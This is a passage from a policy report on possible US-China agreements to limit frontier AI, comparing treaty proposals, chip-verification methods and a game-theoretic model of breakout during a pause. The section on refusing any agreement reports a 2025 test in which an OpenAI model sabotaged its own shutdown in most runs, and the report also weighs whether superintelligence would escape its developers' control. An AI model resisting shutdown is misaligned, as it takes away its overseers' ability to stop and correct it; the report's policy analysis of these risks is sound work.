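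China's hold over rare earths would therefore help a deal in one respect, although American officials usually treat it purely as a problem. It makes throttling harmful to the United States, which gives Washington a reason to stop once China complies. Fear of the technology would also help, because American leaders who believe that a race could end in disaster even for the winner will value a throttled race less and a deal more.

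The main difficulty is that the United States has already done much of what it could threaten, since it restricts both chip exports and rented compute. It could still cut off maintenance of chipmaking machines if the Netherlands agreed. It could also stop licensing the H200, though China has bought few of those chips. Offering to relax existing controls in stages might now sway Beijing more than threatening to add new ones.

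Such an offer is also risky for the United States, because China could stop complying at any time and the chips it had received would keep working for years. The United States would therefore want to deliver them slowly, while China would want enough of them early on to believe that more were coming.

### Agreeing on near-equal terms

Other proposals would have the leader accept near equality from the beginning. The AI Futures Project, an American group that publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, set out its Plan A in July 2026. In Plan A, countries reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

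In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty. It would stop countries from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they could do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². By common estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit. Countries could keep using existing AI, but they would have to put larger groups of AI chips in monitored facilities and stop research that led towards superintelligence.

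The MIRI researchers concede that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets through verification. They also accept that it would create some openings for authoritarian governments, though they think fewer than the current race creates. They still favor the agreement because they consider the danger from racing to superintelligence greater than these drawbacks.

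The treaty's appeal to the United States depends on whether developers could control superintelligence. If it would probably escape their control, building it first has little value, and the United States gives up very little by stopping. But the lead might be very valuable if developers could control it, and the treaty would then look unattractive. The same reasoning applies to China, since the treaty would stop the American advance but also end China's own chance to take the lead.

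Equal terms also have a practical advantage. A complete halt would keep the balance of power in AI models from shifting. In Fearon's and Powell's theoretical models, bargains are hard to keep when the parties expect such a shift. Both sides could also start together, as the navies did in the 1920s when they scrapped ships on a common timetable.

But equal limits on models would not make the two countries equal in chips. If the United States had 11 times as much compute as China, as Anthropic expects under tighter controls, it could restart training and pull ahead quickly if the treaty failed. China would probably ask for a limit on stocks of chips or for more chips of its own. The United States would worry about losing its lead, which gives it time to respond if China cheats. Without that lead, undetected cheating would be more dangerous. This is the best argument against equal limits, and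 its strength depends heavily on how soon inspectors would notice a violation.

Plan A would require less of both governments at first. They would have six years between the deal and the pause to get used to dealing with each other and to set up checks. But the plan would allow AI to become much more capable before the pause. Three more years of four- or fivefold annual growth would increase the compute used for the best models 64- to 125-fold by 2029. The pause would also be due to start when one country might be well ahead, and that country would have a strong reason to ask for a delay.

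A fixed restart date in 2040 also tempts each side to design models, build power stations and collect chips as the date approaches, so that it is ready before the other. The great powers of the 1920s set an end date for their halt in battleship building and extended it once, but Japan left before they could extend it again. The MIRI draft has no such date, which avoids a final rush but leaves the parties to agree on when AI has become safe enough. A country that expected to do better in a renewed race would have a reason to decide early that it had.

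### Refusing any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject these proposals. They argue that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, so a limit that slowed everyone else would help it. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies did not, so the United States would be the only country that really stopped.

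Dodge and Hochberg also call it a mistake to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and plan a phishing campaign, which tricks people into giving up passwords, and an inspector would see no change in the model. Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology supports this worry. Dodge and Hochberg think a government can instead restrict the supply of chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and trained people. They want the United States to deny all of these to China and its allies, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

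President Trump shares some of this outlook. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But he has been willing to sell China H200 chips, a sale that Dodge and Hochberg's policy would forbid.

Their historical evidence is weaker than their argument about technology. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the victors had imposed that treaty on a defeated country. The other powers also knew about the violations and chose not to act, so the case shows a failure of enforcement more than of detection. China broke some of its promises on missiles and hacking but kept others that cost it money.

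Dodge and Hochberg's recommendation to deny China chips also depends on controlling where chips go, which they say is barely possible. To show that nobody could enforce a treaty, they describe how restricted chips leak out. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained such chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to them through cloud services. The same leaks undermine denial. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China has much of what it would need to check a limit on their use. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that denial helps even when it works only partly, whereas a treaty with a few serious leaks might be worse than none. That is a fair reply, but it supports better enforcement with or without a treaty.

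A state that refuses an agreement still faces the danger from AI itself. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in seven of 100 runs with one. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But an American lead would not make American models easier to shut down, and developing them as fast as possible would leave less time to learn how to make them so.

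Hochberg has founded and sold four semiconductor companies, so he is close to an industry that the policy would promote. According to the paper, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section on the state of AI, and the two authors edited it.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What China gains | What happens to the gap | Who moves first | What stops the United States from reneging |
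|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, then negotiate (Anthropic, Amodei) | Talks and lower shared risks, but no chips | It grows, unless American companies spend the lead on a slowdown | American companies on safety, China on accepting a subordinate position | Outside evaluators could expose a company, but nothing binds the government |
| Threaten supply (Salib) | Relief from throttling and a chance to draw level | It can close over time | The United States makes the threat, then both accept limits | The cost of throttling, including Chinese retaliation |
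| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Near-equal terms from 2029 | It narrows, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Both together | Mutual checks and the prospect that China would also resume |
| MIRI's draft treaty | An end to the American advance | The lead in models disappears, but a lead in chips may remain | Both together | Monitoring of chips and the prospect that China would also resume |
| No agreement (Dodge and Hochberg) | Nothing | The United States makes it as large as it can | The United States acts alone | It makes no promise to break |

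None of the proposals deals well with the possibility that the United States breaks its word. American law could help. If Congress set limits on American companies, as the AI Futures Project has suggested in its tentative proposals for domestic pacing, a government that wanted to race again would have to change the law in public, which would give China some warning. Such a law would not bind a future Congress, and a secret government project might escape it. But it would give China more assurance than a president's promise, and the United States could pass it before negotiations began.

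The proposals also imply different dates for a deal, and the right date depends on whether American leverage is growing or shrinking. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints in AI have a half-life of five to ten years. If these estimates are right, the United States would have 66 to 81% of its present leverage in 2029, when Plan A's deal begins, and 29 to 54% in 2035, when the pause is due. A government that believed these figures would try to trade some of its leverage soon. Anthropic expects the American advantage to widen if Washington closes the loopholes, in which case waiting would bring better terms. China will refuse a deal based on Anthropic's forecast for as long as it believes its chip industry can catch up.

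## Verifying an AI agreement and how long it could hold

Any agreement to limit frontier AI would depend on each government being able to detect the other's violations early enough to respond. Some verification methods could be used soon, but most of those that would best protect secrets need years of development. During a long pause, both countries would probably keep acquiring chips, so a government that cheated late could move faster than one that cheated early.

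### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Governments would first declare where their large groups of AI chips were and what they used them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work had happened, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres were not also doing other large jobs, and that there were no undeclared data centres. A government that wanted to cheat would target the weakest check, so perfect monitoring of known sites would achieve little if hidden ones were easy to build.

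This RAND working paper, released before formal peer review, covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. That limit keeps inspectors out of ordinary businesses, but it could miss dangerous uses of a finished model, which might need far fewer chips.

AI is difficult to inspect for the reason Vaynman and Volpe give. Companies can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the chips look the same from outside in both cases. Inspectors therefore need information from inside the data centre, where companies keep their most valuable secrets.

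### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of them without AI chips. Satellites can spot a new data centre but are unlikely to show what kind of computers it holds. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a large project may not need a large building.

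New chips would be fairly easy to track, but millions are already in use and nobody has kept a central record of them. Governments would have to declare their chips, and inspectors would count a random sample and install cameras to check that the chips stayed in place. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin within a year if governments allowed access.

Chips could also report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method depends on a secret digital key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could protect the key from a capable state.

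They add that verification is easier when fewer countries have AI chips, because fewer governments then have to cooperate. American export controls might therefore make an agreement easier to verify, even though they make China less willing to sign one.

MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), shows how far such tracking might go. It would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies.

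### Checking what the chips do

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, inspections and cameras | Where declared chips are, and that they stay there | The location and layout of data centres | Usable within a year |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Two to four years of work |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That a group is not part of a large training run | The equipment, but no code | Usable within a year |
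| Sensors for power use and similar readings | Whether chips are doing more than their owner declared | Levels of activity, but no code | Some technical problems unsolved |
| Taps on data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Sensitive data, unless a secure device analyses it | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Re-running samples of declared work | That the work happened as declared | Models, code and data, inside a jointly secured facility | One to five years of work |
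| Security features built into chips | What each chip did, in the most detail | Very little if they are secure, possibly a lot if not | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure enough |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Usable soon, but reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Whatever spies can find | Already in use |

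The estimates in years come from Scher and Thiergart (November 2024), and most of the other judgments from Baker and colleagues (mid-2025). Later work may have changed both.

Limits on connections are the most promising of the early options. To train a large model, thousands of chips must continually exchange large amounts of data. A much smaller group can answer users' questions, and it needs to send out only text. Inspectors could put chips into groups of, say, 128 with slow outside connections, and check the cabling without seeing any code. But slow connections could also block permitted work, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the limits useless.

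Repeating parts of a training run gives inspectors much more information. The developer would keep a detailed record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts to check that the results matched. If a tenth of the record were false, a random sample of 30 parts would have a 96% chance of including at least one false part. But inspectors need the model, the code and the data to repeat the work. Baker and colleagues suggest doing it in a facility that the two sides secure together. The inspecting side would supply and protect the computers, while the inspected side would control what information left the building, which might be only a finding on whether the developer had complied.

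Nobody has built such a facility for two rival governments. On a smaller scale, the UK's AI Security Institute has used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, but those two organisations trusted each other far more than the US and Chinese governments do.

Scher and Thiergart note that greater access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read a developer's code does not need a special chip to work out what the code does. An agreement signed soon would therefore expose more sensitive information than one signed after years of research, which makes Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and keeping secrets harder. Scher and colleagues accept this exposure at first. They would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, with less frequent visits once tamper-resistant chips could do some of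 the checking.

### Relying on people

Large projects are hard to hide partly because so many people work on them. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With 20 people it is 18%. As AI takes over more of the research, projects may need fewer staff, which would make violations less likely to be reported.

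Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle carry out all four checks. If each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88% of the time. The failures would not be fully independent, because a state planning its deception carefully would try to defeat several layers at once. But tampering with the technical layers would take more people, any of whom might reveal it.

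The technical layers would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure chips could cost $120 billion. By comparison, they mention research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

Scher and Thiergart work at MIRI, which wants to halt frontier AI development and so has a reason to present verification as achievable. But they say that most of the methods they describe need years of research before they can be used. Their optimism depends on governments granting access that neither the United States nor China has offered.

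### Chips that need a licence

Verification technology could also give the United States more to bargain with. One proposal is for chips that stop working after a set period or amount of computing unless a regulator renews their licence. The United States could then sell China chips in return for a limit on AI and keep some leverage after delivery, as a supplier of reactor fuel does.

China would have good reason to distrust a chip that Washington could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reassure China but also make it easier for China to block enforcement. They also describe a version in which the inspected country issues the licences and the other side can only watch, so the arrangement would provide information without creating a new threat.

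### How a follower catches up

Verification helps only if a government still has time to act on what it learns. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to estimate how much time it would have. The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If *L* is the leader's level of capability and *B* the follower's, then

follower's progress per month = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · *r*(*B*) + δ(*L* − *B*)

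The first term is the follower's own research. It starts from a basic speed *a*, grows at rate γ as the follower gets more computing power, and is multiplied by *r*(*B*), which rises as the follower's AI models get better at helping with research. The second term is diffusion, or what the follower learns from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's main example.

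Diffusion depends on the gap, so it fades as the follower catches up. Suppose both countries advance 5 units a month, so a six-month lead is 30 units. The follower gets 1 unit a month from its own research and 4 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower at first continues at 5 units a month. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion gives it only 2 units a month and its speed falls to 3. Near the end it advances little more than 1 unit a month. Catching up takes about 12 months instead of six.

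The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that the two are consistent if diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the true share. If the follower kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

If Gan is roughly right about diffusion, Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead is too pessimistic. A leader six months ahead could stop for almost a year before the follower caught up, although by then the leader would have no time left to respond to anything.

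### Why the response window shrinks

In a mutual pause, both countries stop improving their AI and the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes they keep adding chips, so computing power doubles every six months. He also assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles research speed, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts 12 months into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day.

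The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. It falls by less than half in the first year because diffusion does not speed up with the follower's computing power. In the main example, the catch-up time is also the leader's response window, because Gan assumes the leader can restart as soon as it discovers a breakout.

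A pause therefore does not fully prevent the shifts in power that undermine bargains in Powell's model. Gan shows that each side's ability to break out can keep growing while the visible gap stays the same. A government that watched only the gap would wrongly think its warning time had not changed.

### When monitoring is worth its cost

Gan gives each country a payoff for each outcome. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, which is 1.5 more than the 1.0 from racing. A successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get 1.0, the same as from racing.

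A government that complies receives a certain payoff of 2.5, while one that cheats receives 3.2 if it goes undiscovered and 1.0 if it is discovered. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 32%. With a 12-month window, fairly light monitoring provides that chance, even if it would take 31 months on average to discover a violation. A six-month window requires twice as much monitoring for the same chance.

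Both countries pay for monitoring, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. An agreement is therefore possible only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. Gan's condition is

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*k*

where *T* is the payoff from a successful breakout, *C* from cooperation and *R* from a race, *w* is the response window in months, and *k* is the cost of a unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that a country will pay for. The agreement must pass both countries' tests, so the more demanding requirement for deterrence has to fit within the smaller willingness to pay.

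In the main example, monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start of the pause and 1.46 by month 18. The cost reaches the limit of 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. By month 24 the cost would be 1.80, and both countries would rather race.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
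| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement less dangerous and therefore more valuable. Unlike the other figures, 31.8 months marks the point at which the model no longer applies, not the point at which cooperation fails. Gan assumes a pause of 36 months, and after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a secret programme could catch up.

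A follower still six months behind but with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so an agreement could start only if monitoring were much cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the window would need to be only 3.4 months, and an agreement would become possible.

Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, far beyond any of these dates. To sustain it, supporters would have to make monitoring much cheaper or slow the growth in computing power. In Gan's equation, the catch-up time stops falling if the follower's research capacity stops growing, so a ban on adding chips could do as much for a long pause as better inspections. Baker and colleagues also mention slowing chip production as a costly way to keep verification workable, but it would hurt an industry that both governments want to expand.

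### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. Several come from the AI Futures Project's own judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if a single leading country develops AI at full speed. He chose the national payoffs himself, without evidence. The dates are useful for comparing assumptions, but they do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

They also change a great deal with the level of danger. For the main example, Gan chose a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race and 10% under an agreement. His simulation of the two countries gives about 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. With those figures, cooperation held only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower advance than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Extreme danger can therefore make an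 agreement harder to enforce, even though it makes the agreement more valuable.

In the model, a breakout succeeds once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. Yet Gan calculates that a leader that did nothing until the scheduled end of the pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. A breakout is therefore worth fearing only if a temporary lead has great value, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack.

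Cheating can also be deterred in the model even when it would probably succeed. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Few governments would stake their security on those odds. To have a 90% chance of discovering a breakout within the window, each country would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth in the main example.

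The most serious omission is that Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals. Since monitoring has to more than double over the first two years of the pause, inspectors might have to become more intrusive just as each side had more hidden capacity to protect. Including this security risk would probably bring the dates forward. Gan also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, and repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each side would have future benefits to lose.

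### What a larger lead changes

A larger lead gives the leader more time to respond. In a version of the model without diffusion, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead for an agreement to be possible with a follower that has equal computing power, but only 4.9 months ahead if the follower has a quarter as much. This supports part of Anthropic's case for leading first, since an advantage in either chips or models can provide warning time.

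The current American advantage may sustain an agreement for less time than Gan's main example implies. In that example, the follower does research as slowly as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Anthropic forecasts an 11-to-1 American advantage, which would leave China with about 9%. In Gan's example closest to that figure, the follower has the equivalent of about 7%, catches up in 9.1 months, and stops cooperating after month 8.

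Limiting what the follower learns could lengthen the window considerably. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months. The cuts differ in size, and Gan does not estimate how hard either would be. Still, the result suggests that better security at American AI companies could matter as much as tighter chip controls.

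None of this makes the follower more willing to agree. In the main example, each country expects to get half of the control over advanced AI at stake in a race, and a pause preserves those shares. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from the pause, but a successful breakout is still worth as much to it. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.8, or month 2.9 if the leader expects 60%. The rival in the two-period bargaining example refused a frozen split for a similar reason.

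In practice, a bigger lead would probably increase both the leader's warning time and its expected share. The model does not connect the two, so it cannot show which effect would be stronger.
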